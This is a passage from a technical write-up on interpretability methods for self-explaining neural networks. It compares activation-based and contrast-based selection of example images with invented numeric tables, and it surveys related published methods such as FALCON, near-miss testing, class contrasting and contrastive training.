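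This illustrative correction makes the score depend on the whole dataset, so adding images can change the standard deviations and reorder the existing images. If a rare concept has an activation of 1 on one image in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.01, and dividing by it turns the 1 into about 100. An image with that concept will then rank near the bottom for every other concept. A concept that never activates has a standard deviation of zero, so it has to be left out.

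Subtracting the averages matters if the researcher also clips negative values to zero. After the subtraction, any activation below the concept's average is negative, so clipping discards it even if it was originally positive. Dividing without subtracting leaves zero where it was, so clipping removes only activations that were already negative.

As another illustration, one could replace the activations with the contributions θ_i(x)h_i(x) to a chosen class. Reversing or rescaling a concept changes its activation and relevance in ways that cancel, so the contributions stay the same. However, they can still be negative, and the selected images would no longer show only what activates the concept. An image could rank highly because the parametrizer assigned the concept a large relevance score for that image.

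### Large numbers of concepts

Each additional concept adds a term to the subtracted sum, while h_i(x) remains a single term. If k concepts vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between a concept's activation and its contrast score is 1/√k. That is 0.45 for five concepts, 0.1 for a hundred and 0.01 for ten thousand. Real concepts are neither independent nor equally variable, so these numbers only roughly indicate how quickly the correlation falls as concepts are added.

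A SENN has few concepts, which limits this problem, but even with five concepts, the other four together vary twice as much as the one of interest. In a sparse autoencoder with many thousands of entries, a few dozen weak activations are enough to outweigh a strong one. The highest-contrast set may then consist mostly of nearly blank images, which activate hardly any entries.

Subtracting either the mean or the maximum of the other activations would prevent this. The table compares these two illustrative variants with the original score for a network with 1,001 concepts.

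| Activation of concept i | Other activations | Minus the sum | Minus the mean | Minus the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Forty at 0.5, the rest at 0 | −10 | 9.98 | 9.5 |
| 10 | One at 10, the rest at 0 | 0 | 9.99 | 0 |
| 0 | All at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original score ranks the blank image above the first image, where concept i is twenty times as active as any other concept. Subtracting the mean corrects this but almost removes the penalty for other active concepts. In the second row, another concept is just as active as concept i, yet the score falls by only 0.01. With so many concepts, the ranking is nearly the same as ranking by highest activation.

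Subtracting the largest activation among the other concepts penalizes an image for a strong competing concept and ignores weaker ones. However, it doesn't account for how many other concepts are strongly active. If the target concept's activation is the same, an image with one other concept at 4 gets the same score as an image with fifty others at 4. The score is also sensitive to scale, because a concept whose activations are generally large will nearly always be the one subtracted.

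This variant has a close published relative. To obtain selective stimuli, Nguyen and colleagues describe maximising the softmax of a unit's activation, or its logarithm, instead of the activation itself. The softmax turns the activations in a layer into positive shares that add up to 1:

s_i(x) = exp(h_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(h_j(x))

Ranking images by s_i gives the same order as ranking them by

h_i(x) − log Σ_{j≠i} exp(h_j(x))

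The subtracted term is a smooth version of the largest activation among the other concepts. It is close to that maximum when one activation is much larger than the rest, and somewhat above it when several are equally strong. The smoothness helps gradient ascent, which can otherwise change direction abruptly when a different concept's activation becomes the largest.

The softmax does not solve the problem with signs. It depends only on the differences between activations, so it doesn't separate a competing activation near zero from a strongly negative one. The image with activations (1, −6, −4) gets a share of 99.2% for concept 1, and the one with (5, 0, 0) gets 98.7%.

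### Combining the corrections

Each correction deals with a different problem, so a researcher may need more than one. The table shows several versions of the score for concept 1 on four invented images, from a network with three concepts on the same scale.

| Activations | Activation only | Original contrast | Clipped sum | Absolute values | Largest | Clipped, then largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
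| (5, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, −6, −4) | 1 | 11 | 1 | −9 | 5 | 1 |
| (6, 4, 0) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (6, 4, 4) | 6 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

The original contrast score ranks the second image first. Subtracting only the largest other activation ties that image with (5, 0, 0), because its largest other activation is −4 and subtracting −4 adds 4. Clipping before subtracting breaks the tie. The last two images differ only in whether a second competitor is present, which the clipped sum detects but the clipped maximum does not.

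For a SENN with a handful of signed concepts, it makes sense to divide each concept's activation by its standard deviation, clip the other concepts' negative values to zero, and subtract their sum from the activation of the concept being shown. If strong negative activations are important to the predictions, absolute values are safer than clipping. A large sparse autoencoder with no negative activations doesn't need clipping. Subtracting only the largest of the other activations after division, instead of their sum, keeps blank images from filling the highest-contrast set, though rare features still need care.

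## Why the two rules select different images

Both rankings use the same table of activations, but a small example can show how they select different images. Suppose a SENN trained on handwritten digits has three concepts. Concept 1 responds to diagonal strokes, concept 2 to a horizontal bar at the top of the digit, and concept 3 to a horizontal line lower down. The activations and the digits paired with them are invented.

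| Image | Plausible digit | Activations | Contrast for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 with a long stroke, a top bar and a crossbar | (9, 6, 5) | −2 |
| B | 7 with a top bar and hardly any crossbar | (8, 5, 1) | 2 |
| E | 2 with a straight neck and a flat base | (7, 1, 3) | 3 |
| C | 1 written as a bare slanted line | (5, 0, 0) | 5 |
| D | Shorter slanted 1 with a tiny flag at the top | (4, 0.5, 0) | 3.5 |

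For concept 1, activation ranks the images A, B, E, C, D, and contrast ranks them C, D, E, B, A. If a researcher shows two images per concept, the two sets share no images. A reader who sees A and B will probably name the concept "7", while a reader who sees C and D will say "1" or perhaps "slanted line". All four images contain a diagonal stroke, but A and B also share a top bar, so a reader can't tell from them which of the two features the concept responds to. C and D lack the strokes that activate the concept most.

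With three images per concept, the two sets share E, and with four they share B, C and E. This overlap is partly forced because there are only five images to choose from. Two sets of l images from a dataset of n must overlap only if 2l is greater than n, so two sets of ten images chosen from thousands can easily have none in common.

The contrast ranking can also change when the activations of concept 1 stay the same. If E activated concept 3 at 2 instead of 3, the activation ranking for concept 1 would not change, but E's contrast would rise from 3 to 4 and it would overtake D. The reader would then see a 1 and a 2, and "diagonal stroke" would be a more natural name for the concept than "1".

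### When two images change places

Write R_i(x) for the summed activation of every concept except i, so that the contrast score is h_i(x) − R_i(x). Suppose image A has a higher activation of concept i than image B. A loses to B on contrast when

h_i(A) − R_i(A) < h_i(B) − R_i(B)

Moving the terms for concept i to one side gives the exact condition for a reversal:

h_i(A) − h_i(B) < R_i(A) − R_i(B)

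The left side is A's lead in concept i, and the right side is A's total excess in the other concepts. The two images swap order when ranked by contrast if the lead is smaller than the excess, and they tie if the lead equals the excess.

| Pair, higher activation first | Lead in concept 1 | Excess in the other concepts | Order on contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 5 | Reversed |
| B and E | 1 | 2 | Reversed |
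| E and C | 2 | 4 | Reversed |
| C and D | 1 | −0.5 | Unchanged |

The five images form ten pairs, and the two rules order nine of them differently. C ranks above D under both rules because it has a higher activation of concept 1 and a lower activation of everything else. E and D nearly keep their order too, since the one with the higher activation of concept 1 leads by 3 and its activation of everything else is higher by 3.5.

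With only two concepts, the condition can be shown on a plot where each image is a point, with concept 1 on the horizontal axis and concept 2 on the vertical axis. Activation ranks the points by how far right they are. Points with equal contrast lie on a line that climbs at 45 degrees, and lines further to the right have higher contrast. A point to the left of A has higher contrast than A if it lies below the 45-degree line through A.

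The two rules select different sets only when an image outside the highest-activation set ranks above one inside it by contrast. If two images inside the top ten change places, the set stays the same.

### When the rules agree

The two rules select the same images if no activation is negative, only one concept is active on each image, and enough images activate the concept. If an image activates concept i, its other activations are zero, so its contrast equals its activation. If an image activates another concept, its activation of concept i is zero and its contrast is negative. The images that activate concept i therefore come first in both rankings, in the same order.

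If fewer than l images activate the concept, the two rules fill the remaining places differently. All the other images tie at zero activation, so the activation ranking fills those places arbitrarily. The contrast ranking fills them with the images on which the other concepts are weakest.

A trained SENN is unlikely to meet the condition exactly, because the weighted sums at the end of its encoder are rarely zero. But the two rules still give the same ranking if R_i is the same on every image, or if it rises with h_i by less than one unit per unit of h_i. For example, three images with activations (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (6, 3, 0) have contrasts of 1, 2 and 3 for the first concept, so both rules rank them in the same order even though two concepts are active on every image.

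Several such overlaps can add up and reverse the ranking. Suppose three images have activations (2, 1.2, 1.2), (4, 2.4, 2.4) and (6, 3.6, 3.6). Each of the other two concepts rises by only 0.6 for each unit of concept 1, but together they rise by 1.2. The contrasts are −0.4, −0.8 and −1.2, so the image with the highest activation of concept 1 has the lowest contrast.

### How correlated concepts pull the rankings apart

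The same reasoning gives an estimate for a whole dataset if we assume that a network has k concepts, each with a variance of 1, and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The formula that follows comes from these assumptions, and nobody has measured it on a trained network.

The covariance of two quantities says how far they rise and fall together, and it equals their correlation when both have a variance of 1. Each of the k − 1 other concepts has covariance ρ with concept i, and the contrast score subtracts them all, so

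Cov(h_i, c_i) = 1 − (k − 1)ρ

The variance of the subtracted sum is (k − 1) + (k − 1)(k − 2)ρ. The variance of the contrast score adds the variance of h_i, which is 1, and takes away twice the covariance between h_i and the sum:

Var(c_i) = 1 + (k − 1) + (k − 1)(k − 2)ρ − 2(k − 1)ρ = k + ρ(k − 1)(k − 4)

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between activation and contrast:

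Corr(h_i, c_i) = (1 − (k − 1)ρ) / √(k + ρ(k − 1)(k − 4))

| Number of concepts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| 20 | 0.22 | −0.13 | −0.38 | −0.65 |

The ρ = 0 column matches the 1/√k rule for uncorrelated concepts. The correlation between activation and contrast falls to zero at ρ = 1/(k − 1), which is 0.25 for five concepts and about 0.05 for twenty. Above that value, images with high activation tend to have low contrast, so in a network with many concepts, even a weak correlation among the concepts is enough to make the two rankings oppose each other.

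At the other extreme, ρ reaches its minimum of −1/(k − 1), and the formula gives a correlation of exactly 1. This happens, for example, when exactly one concept is active on each image, always at the same strength, and every concept is active equally often. This example is a special case of the condition under which the rules agree.

Real concepts are not all equally correlated with each other, but activation and contrast are still negatively correlated whenever a straight line fitted to R_i against h_i has a slope greater than 1. For the five digits, the slope is about 2 and the correlation between the two scores is −0.82. These digits are an extreme case because concept 1 has a correlation of 0.89 with concept 2 and 0.81 with concept 3.

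A correlation over the whole dataset also overstates how much the two rules agree on the top images. For example, if five concepts are uncorrelated and their activations are normally distributed, the two scores have a correlation of 0.45. Yet the top ten of 10,000 images by each rule will have, on average, less than one image in common.

### Strokes that usually occur together

Suppose a dataset contains 7s and 0s but no 1s. Every diagonal stroke now comes with a top bar. A network with one concept for the stroke and another for the bar might give these activations:

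| Image | Stroke | Bar | Contrast for the stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 7 with a short bar | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Faint 7 with a broken bar | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest-contrast images are the two defective 7s. They lack the bar, which shifts attention to the stroke, but a reader who doesn't know how the researcher chose them might conclude that the concept responds to bad handwriting. Adding a few slanted 1s to the dataset would solve this problem, because they have the stroke without the bar and would become the highest-contrast images. The usefulness of the contrast set therefore depends on the exceptions in the dataset. The clear 7 would still have the highest activation, as long as no 1 activates the stroke concept more strongly.

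Two concepts may be active together because the encoder has correctly separated the stroke from the bar and people write 7s with both. Or the encoder may have learned two blurred concepts that each respond partly to the stroke and partly to the bar. The contrast rule subtracts the bar concept's activation in both cases. If the concepts are blurred, the subtraction removes part of what concept 1 responds to, and the selected images may suggest a cleaner concept than the network has.

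### A broad concept beside a narrow one

In the digit example, the stroke and the bar can each appear without the other. In some other pairs of concepts, only one can appear without the other. Every dog is an animal, so a network with a concept for each will usually activate "animal" whenever it activates "dog". The next table shows invented activations for a network that also has a concept for birds.

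| Photograph | Animal | Dog | Bird | Contrast for "animal" | Contrast for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, close up | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Dog in a field | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Parrot | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 | −13 |
| Horse | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Lizard | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two highest activations of "animal" belong to dogs, so a reader would probably name the concept "dog". Contrast selects the horse and the lizard, the animals without a concept of their own. They have so little else in common that the reader may well arrive at "animal". This is partly luck, because if horses were the only animals in the dataset besides dogs and birds, the contrast set would be all horses and the reader would say "horse". The contrast set also depends on what else the network has learned. If it gained a horse concept in a later training run, horses would drop out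 of the contrast set for "animal" even if the "animal" concept did not change.

The result is worse for the narrow concept, "dog". The car has the highest contrast because it activates nothing and scores 0, while every dog activates "animal" more than "dog" and so scores below 0. Ranking by activation puts both dogs first. Contrast would work if dogs activated "dog" more strongly than "animal", but which activation is larger may reflect only the arbitrary scale of each concept.

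### Duplicate concepts

Two concepts can also be copies of each other. Suppose that h₂(x) = h₁(x) on every image. The contrast score for concept 1 is then

c₁(x) = h₁(x) − h₁(x) − Σ_{j≥3} h_j(x) = −Σ_{j≥3} h_j(x)

When the model has two identical copies of a concept, the concept's activation cancels out of its contrast score, so the ranking depends only on how weakly the remaining concepts respond. If activations can't be negative, the highest possible score is 0, which a blank image reaches. With three identical copies, the score becomes −h₁(x) minus the activations of the remaining concepts, so stronger activation of the concept lowers its contrast.

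Near-copies cause almost the same problem as exact copies, which may be rare. If h₂ equals h₁ plus a small error, the subtraction cancels the part they share and leaves the error, so the researcher would be choosing images by slight differences between two concepts that mean the same thing. If the copy had the opposite sign, so that h₂ = −h₁, the subtraction would give 2h₁ minus the remaining terms, and the activation of h₁ would count twice.

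Neuroscientists have met this problem with real neurons. They build an image that drives a neuron as strongly as possible, using a "digital twin", a network trained to predict how each recorded neuron will respond. *Most discriminative stimuli for functional cell type clustering* (Burg, Zenkel and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attempt to make such images more specific by also suppressing all the other neurons. The paper reports that this is often impossible in practice, because a recording usually contains several neurons of the same type, which respond alike.

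Their solution is to compare groups. The algorithm starts by assigning neurons to clusters at random. It builds one image per cluster that raises the average response of that cluster and keeps the averages of the others low, then moves each neuron to the cluster whose image drives it most. It repeats the two steps until no neuron moves. It also tries splitting each cluster and keeps the split if the clusters become easier to tell apart. For cluster c, the image x maximises

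J_c = log [ exp(r̄_c(x)/τ) / ((1/K) Σ_k exp(r̄_k(x)/τ)) ]

Here r̄_c(x) is the average response of cluster c, K is the number of clusters, and τ controls how heavily the score penalises strong responses from other clusters. Burg and colleagues report that the method recovered functional groups of neurons in the retinas of mice and marmosets and in V4, an area of the visual cortex, in macaques.

The same idea could repair the contrast score for duplicate concepts, although this use is only an illustration. Suppose concepts 1 and 2 are copies, concept 3 is different, and three images have activations (9, 9, 4), (6, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The original contrast scores for concept 1 are −4, 0 and 0, so the second image ties with the third, which activates none of the concepts. Averaging concepts 1 and 2 and subtracting only concept 3 gives scores of 5, 6 and 0, which puts the third image last.

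To group concepts, the researcher must decide how similar two concepts have to be to share a group. If "animal" and "dog" were in one group, the score could no longer show how they differ. Neurons in the brain may not fall into clean groups either. Burg and colleagues cite work on the mouse primary visual cortex that suggests a mixture of distinct types and gradual variation.

### Why sparsity does not prevent overlap

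The sparsity that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rely on might rule these cases out. Their loss has no explicit sparsity term, so the example here is a common penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the activations, averaged over the dataset.

Suppose two concepts each have an activation of 1 on 20 of 100 images and 0 on the others. If they are active on the same 20 images, their correlation is 1. If they have no active images in common, it is −0.25. The total activation is 40 in both cases, so the penalty is the same. The penalty limits total activation but doesn't control which concepts are active together.

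The penalty on absolute activations also doesn't discourage duplicate concepts. Splitting a concept with an activation of 6 into two copies with an activation of 3 each leaves the sum of absolute values at 6. If both copies keep the original relevance score, the prediction and the stability term do not change, and the decoder can add the copies together to recover the original activation. A penalty on squared activations would be lower for the copies, at 3² + 3² = 18 instead of 6² = 36. Only a penalty on the number of active concepts would directly discourage duplicates.

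Reconstruction somewhat discourages duplicate concepts, because a duplicate takes up an activation that could have stored something else about the image. The strength of this pressure depends on the weight ξ, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set to 2 × 10⁻⁵ whenever the network learned its concepts. The encoder can also reduce the sum of absolute values without becoming more selective. If it divides every activation by ten while the relevance scores and the decoder compensate, the penalty falls to a tenth of its value, but the same concepts remain active on the same images.

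For nested concepts, a strong penalty could change the meaning of the broad one. If the "dog" concept carried enough information on its own, the network would reduce activation by switching "animal" off for dogs. The two rules might then select the same images, but the "animal" concept would now mean "animal other than a dog".

Two student projects tried more directly to reduce the overlap between concepts. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* replaces the autoencoder with a β-VAE, which encodes each image as a probability distribution and adds a penalty that pushes the concepts towards independence. In the explanation it examines for a 7, two of the concepts still overlap. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* points out that ordinary autoencoders do not guarantee separate factors, and also uses β-VAEs. Its experiments found no clear advantage in the diversity of concepts, which it says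 is hard to compare between the two models.

Even if training had made the concepts independent, the two rules would still rank images differently. With five independent concepts (ρ = 0), the correlation between activation and contrast is only 0.45. To bring the rankings together, training would have to make the concepts mutually exclusive, which is a stronger requirement than independence and doesn't suit digits made of several strokes.

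### Published comparisons

No one appears to have published a measurement of how often the two rules disagree on a trained SENN. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola printed only highest-activation images, and the student review illustrates latent traversal, not contrast, as the alternative. Gandini and Genoni, in *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME*, reran a SENN on MNIST with 98.9% accuracy and concluded that its explanations were not meaningful. They compared the SENN with two methods that explain a network after training, so their study does not show whether other example images would have helped.

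The closest experimental data come from the macaque visual cortex. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* describes a public dataset of recordings from area V4 of three monkeys. The monkeys saw 640 grey images of objects such as cars, faces and fruit on natural backgrounds, along with synthetic images, some of which researchers had designed to produce high activity at a single recording site. Each image appeared between 31 and 51 times, and the analyses used the average response. One could rank the 640 images for each site by activation and by contrast, then count how many appear in both top tens. The same calculation would apply to learned concepts, though here the count would describe neurons.

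For a SENN, a researcher can measure the overlap between the two rules' selections using only the saved activations. The researcher would select l images per concept by each rule, then report the share that the two sets have in common and the correlations between concepts. The researcher should repeat this for several values of l and several training runs, since a new run can change the concepts and their signs. The researcher should also compare the original contrast score with a version corrected for sign and scale. Without that comparison, a low overlap might come from arbitrary features of the encoding rather than from how often concepts are active together, which is what the measurement is meant to reveal.

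## Other meanings of contrast in concept visualisation

The contrast score compares one concept with all the others on the same image. Researchers also use "contrast" for several methods that compare something else, so good results from one of them are not evidence for the contrast score.

| Method | What researchers compare | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast score | One concept and all the others, on the same image | Which images activate this concept almost alone? |
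| Weakly activating images | Images with high and low activation of one concept | What do the top images have that the others lack? |
| Near misses | The top examples and similar inputs that leave the concept inactive | Is the description too broad? |
| Class contrasting | The evidence for two classes | Why did the model choose this class over that one? |
| Contrastive training | Images with one another, while the network is still learning | How can a network learn more distinct concepts? |

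### Removing words with weakly activating images

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, developed a method called FALCON. It describes a feature, one of the numbers in the last layer of a trained vision model, with a short list of words. It works as follows:

1. Collect the images whose activation of the feature is above a threshold.
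2. Crop each image to the region that affects the feature most.
3. Find the five captions that best match each crop in a very large collection of web captions. The matching uses CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a common space.
4. Give each word in the captions a score that is high if it appears in well-matching captions for many of the crops, and keep the words above a cut-off.
5. Caption a set of weakly activating images in the same way, and discard every word that describes them too.

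For one feature, the top images showed komondors, large white dogs with corded coats. The highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30), followed by "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". The weakly activating images also produced "white" and "dog", so FALCON discarded them and kept the other four words. For another feature, the weakly activating images were other vans and similar vehicles, and the remaining words included "ambulance" and "side".

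The weakly activating images do not simply come from the bottom of the ranking. FALCON first scales each image's list of activations to length 1, then selects images that meet two conditions:

h_i(x) < ε and Σ_{j≠i} h_j(x) μ_j ≥ β

Here μ_j is the average activation of feature j over the top images. The first condition requires the target feature to be weak, with ε set to that feature's average activation over the dataset. The second requires the image to resemble the top images on all the other features, and Kalibhat and colleagues set β to 0.7.

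The contrast score is higher for images on which the other concepts have low activation, whereas FALCON selects images on which they are as active as before. An invented example with features for corded texture, dogs and whiteness shows the difference.

| Photograph | Activations | Contrast for corded texture | Similarity to the komondor on the other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komondor | (9, 7, 6) | −4 | (reference) |
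| White poodle | (0.5, 7, 6) | −12.5 | 0.71 |
| Black labrador | (0, 8, 0) | −8 | 0.54 |
| Mop | (7, 0, 1) | 6 | 0.07 |

The mop ranks first by contrast and the poodle last. FALCON selects the poodle, the only photograph with weak corded texture and a similarity above 0.7. The mop shows that the feature can activate without a dog, and the poodle shows that a white dog isn't enough to activate it.

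FALCON can discard words that matter. The poodle shows that whiteness alone does not activate the feature, but the feature might still respond only to texture that is both corded and white. To rule this out, we would need a picture of something corded and brown. FALCON also depends on finding suitable images, and Kalibhat and colleagues found none for one pair of features they examined together.

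In a user study, people saw the top images, the weakly activating images and six words from FALCON, and judged which words described only the top images. They accepted 84% of the words overall and 95% of those FALCON ranked first. In a second study, of 115 features, people used the same criterion to choose among word lists from three methods, and preferred FALCON's 86% of the time. This comparison favours FALCON because it selects its words by that criterion and the other two methods do not.

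### Testing descriptions with near misses

FALCON writes a feature's description using near misses, which are images that resemble the top examples but barely activate the feature. Near misses can also test a finished description.

Paulo and colleagues explain why random examples are a weak test for sparse autoencoders. Most features in their study were active on less than 0.1% of the text, so random inactive passages have almost nothing in common with the active ones. Suppose a feature responds to "bank" only when it means the side of a river. If one passage in 10,000 contains the word, a hundred random passages will probably not contain it. The descriptions "the word bank" and "the bank of a river" would then rule out the inactive passages equally well, although the first is too broad.

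As a remedy, Paulo and colleagues suggest in an appendix using the decoder to find near misses, but they report no results for this. In a sparse autoencoder, a feature's decoder direction is the pattern it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Two features with similar directions often have related meanings, since a large autoencoder may split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Passages that activate only one of them are therefore likely to be near misses for the other. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which many descriptions failed to distinguish between similar features.

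*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later put this idea into practice. Its test for each feature includes 50 random inactive passages and up to 50 "harder negatives", on which a feature with a similar decoder direction is active. It evaluates 200 features per autoencoder, half chosen at random and half because removing them damages the language model most. It reports scores for random and harder negatives separately, so easy successes on the random passages don't hide failures on the harder ones.

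In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) used near misses to test explanations of image features. For each of 1,000 features from sparse autoencoders, they found five pairs of images. The vision model represented the two images in a pair similarly, but the feature's activation differed greatly between them. A language model that accepts images was then given one of several kinds of explanation and had to choose the image with the higher activation. The table gives its accuracy for features of the vision model DINOv3, where guessing would score 50%.

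| Dataset | Written description | Top images | Top and low-activation images | Top, low-activation and edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds | 62.8% | 66.3% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| CUB (birds) | 59.0% | 64.3% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| Cars | 61.5% | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| ImageNet (many kinds of object) | 74.1% | 74.7% | 76.9% | 76.2% |

Adding low-activation images improved accuracy on all four datasets. It also did so for a second vision model, by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The gains were smallest on ImageNet, perhaps because its categories differ more obviously than bird species or car models. The language model being tested had written the descriptions itself after seeing the top images. It still did better when shown the images, so the descriptions left out some useful information.

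Low-activation images can't separate two properties that always occur together. Gu and colleagues give the example of one feature for the presence of a pattern and another for its density. An image without the pattern activates neither, so it can't help a reader tell the two features apart.

Their solution is to edit an image. They multiply the feature's activation by a chosen factor, add the resulting change to the vision model's internal representation, and use a decoder to turn the result back into a picture. If a bird's spots become denser as the activation rises, the feature probably represents density. On the bird and car datasets, adding edited images to the top images improved accuracy, but by less than adding low-activation images did. On ImageNet with DINOv3, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 71.4%.

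*CE-Bench* (2025) also compares similar inputs, but uses them to grade a whole autoencoder. It takes two stories that describe the same subject in contrasting ways and averages each feature's activation over each story. The score is the largest difference between a feature's two averages. If three features average (2, 5, 0) on one story and (2, 1, 0.5) on the other, the differences are 0, 4 and 0.5, so the score is 4. An autoencoder can therefore score high because a single feature responds to the changed description, even if its other features are hard to interpret.

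### Contrasting two classes

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) explain why an image classifier predicts one class instead of another. They first explain each class on its own. They take up to 60 images that the model assigns to the class, correctly or not, and divide each into a coarse grid. A hidden layer of the network produces a list of activations at each grid position. They keep the positions that support the class, give more weight to those with the strongest support, and reduce their activations to six recurring patterns. To show what a pattern means, they display small crops from the dataset whose activations are most similar to it in direction.

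These explanations can be nearly identical for similar classes. For the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky, both sets mostly showed the noses, eyes and ears of dogs. To find a difference, Herdt and Otero Baguer train a linear classifier to separate activations that support one class from activations that support the other. If x is the list of activations at one position, the classifier computes

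z = w · x + b

where w and b are learned weights and z is positive on the malamute side. They multiply x by z if z is positive and set it to zero otherwise, so activations that clearly favour the malamute count most. They then extract six patterns as before.

The new crops for the malamute included paws on grass, grass alone and the tops of human heads. The model had apparently learned that malamutes appear near people. To check, the researchers pasted a person into 60 images that the model had labelled as huskies.

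| Image | Average confidence in "husky" | Average confidence in "malamute" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With a person | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| With a black shape instead | 0.342 | 0.189 |

The black shape shows that covering part of the image does not explain the rise for the malamute. The person was cut from a photograph that the model had labelled as a malamute, so something else in the cut-out might have contributed. Still, the result supports a suspicion for which the separate explanations gave no grounds.

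Grass and human heads help this model distinguish these two classes, but they are not part of either dog's appearance, and a comparison with another breed might reveal different patterns. The method helps explain how the model decides between two classes, but not what any individual unit in the network means.

Herdt and Otero Baguer also tested whether their crops contain what the model uses. They stacked the best crop for each of a class's six patterns into one image and checked whether the model assigned it to that class. In a stricter version, every crop came from an image that the model had assigned to another class. For basketball, the crops came from images labelled as a balloon, a racket, a wooden spoon, a rugby ball and a volleyball (twice), and the model labelled the combined image as a basketball. The table shows how many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes passed for the last convolutional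 layer.

| Network | Crops from any image | Crops only from images assigned to other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet34 | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| ResNet50, trained to resist adversarial attacks | 72.8% | 42.9% |

For the ordinary ResNet50, the pass rates fell to 56.3% and 30.0% with an earlier layer. Passing does not prove that the crops make sense to a person. Herdt and Otero Baguer note that their procedure can also be used to fool a classifier, which may be why it worked less well on the network trained to resist such attacks.

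The recombined crops test the explanation of a single class, not the contrast between two. The malamute example comes from the attack-resistant network at the earlier layer, where only 22.0% of classes passed even when the crops could come from any image. The malamute's own crops failed, with a confidence of 0.14, and the model ranked "Eskimo dog" higher. The crops from the contrast with the husky raised the confidence to 0.50, so in this case the contrast also explained the class better.

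The researchers tested the contrast separately. They took images of one class, shifted the hidden activations towards another class along the direction found by the linear classifier, and checked whether the prediction changed to the second class with an average confidence of at least 0.1. It did for 79.5% of the sampled pairs in the attack-resistant network, 34.3% in the ordinary ResNet50 and 29.1% in ResNet34. They tried ten sizes of shift and counted the best one. The test measures how well the direction controls the prediction, but a reader could still misinterpret the crops.

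### Contrastive training

Sawada and Nakamura (2022) used contrast in *C-SENN* to change what a SENN learns. Their earlier version, M-SENN, replaced the decoder with a smaller network to handle photographs of traffic, but its concepts were still hard to interpret. C-SENN adds two terms to the loss.

The first compares images. It rewards the network for giving similar concept activations to images with the same label and different ones to other images. The second compares concepts, using a second copy of each image in which random noise covers everything except the objects that a detector has found. Let R_jk measure how closely the activations of concept j on the original images match those of concept k on the masked copies. The second term is

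Σ_j (1 − R_jj)² + λ Σ_j Σ_{k≠j} R_jk²

The first part is small when each concept responds the same way to an image and its masked copy, which encourages concepts that depend on objects. The second part is small when different concepts respond to different images.

Sawada and Nakamura trained the model, which had 21 learned concepts, to predict four driving actions from traffic scenes. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted actions that were correct with the share of correct actions that the model predicted.

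| Model | Forward | Stop | Right | Left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit concepts | 0.540 | 0.666 | 0.110 | 0.151 | 0.367 |
| M-SENN | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.339 | 0.385 | 0.539 |
| Concepts labelled by people | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.431 | 0.483 | 0.610 |
| C-SENN | 0.772 | 0.744 | 0.486 | 0.469 | 0.618 |

C-SENN predicted better than M-SENN for every action and about as well as the model with human labels. C-SENN's concepts correlated little with one another, but they also correlated little with the concepts that people had labelled. One concept seemed to respond to the right side of each object and another to its foot. Sawada and Nakamura judged interpretability from heat maps of where each concept responded and did not measure whether other people found the concepts clearer.

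After contrastive training, a researcher could still rank images by activation or by contrast, but the training could bring the two rankings closer together. R_jk uses the activations without subtracting their averages. If no activation is negative, R_jk is zero only when concept k is inactive on the masked copy of every image that activates concept j. If the masked copies are good substitutes for the originals, this is nearly the condition under which the two rankings agree. If activations can be negative, positive and negative products can cancel, so R_jk can be zero even when both concepts are active on many images.

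### Relevance maximisation

Relevance maximisation selects the images on which a concept contributes most to a prediction. It is part of concept relevance propagation, a method that traces a class score backwards through a network. At each step, every unit receives a share of the score in proportion to what it contributed:

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) R_j

R_j is the relevance that has reached unit j, z_j is the unit's total input, and z_ij is the part of that input from unit i. A unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives. Researchers represent the unit with the images on which its relevance to a chosen class is highest.

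In a SENN, the first backward step assigns each concept its contribution to the class score, θ_i(x) h_i(x), so "relevance" here means this product, not the relevance score θ_i(x) alone.

The next table extends the digit example with invented numbers. Concept 1 responds to diagonal strokes, and the other two respond to horizontal bars.

| Image | Activations | Contrast for concept 1 | Relevance score for "7" | Contribution to "7" | Relevance score for "1" | Contribution to "1" |
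|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with two bars | (9, 6, 5) | −2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| 7 with a short top bar | (6, 3, 0) | 3 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
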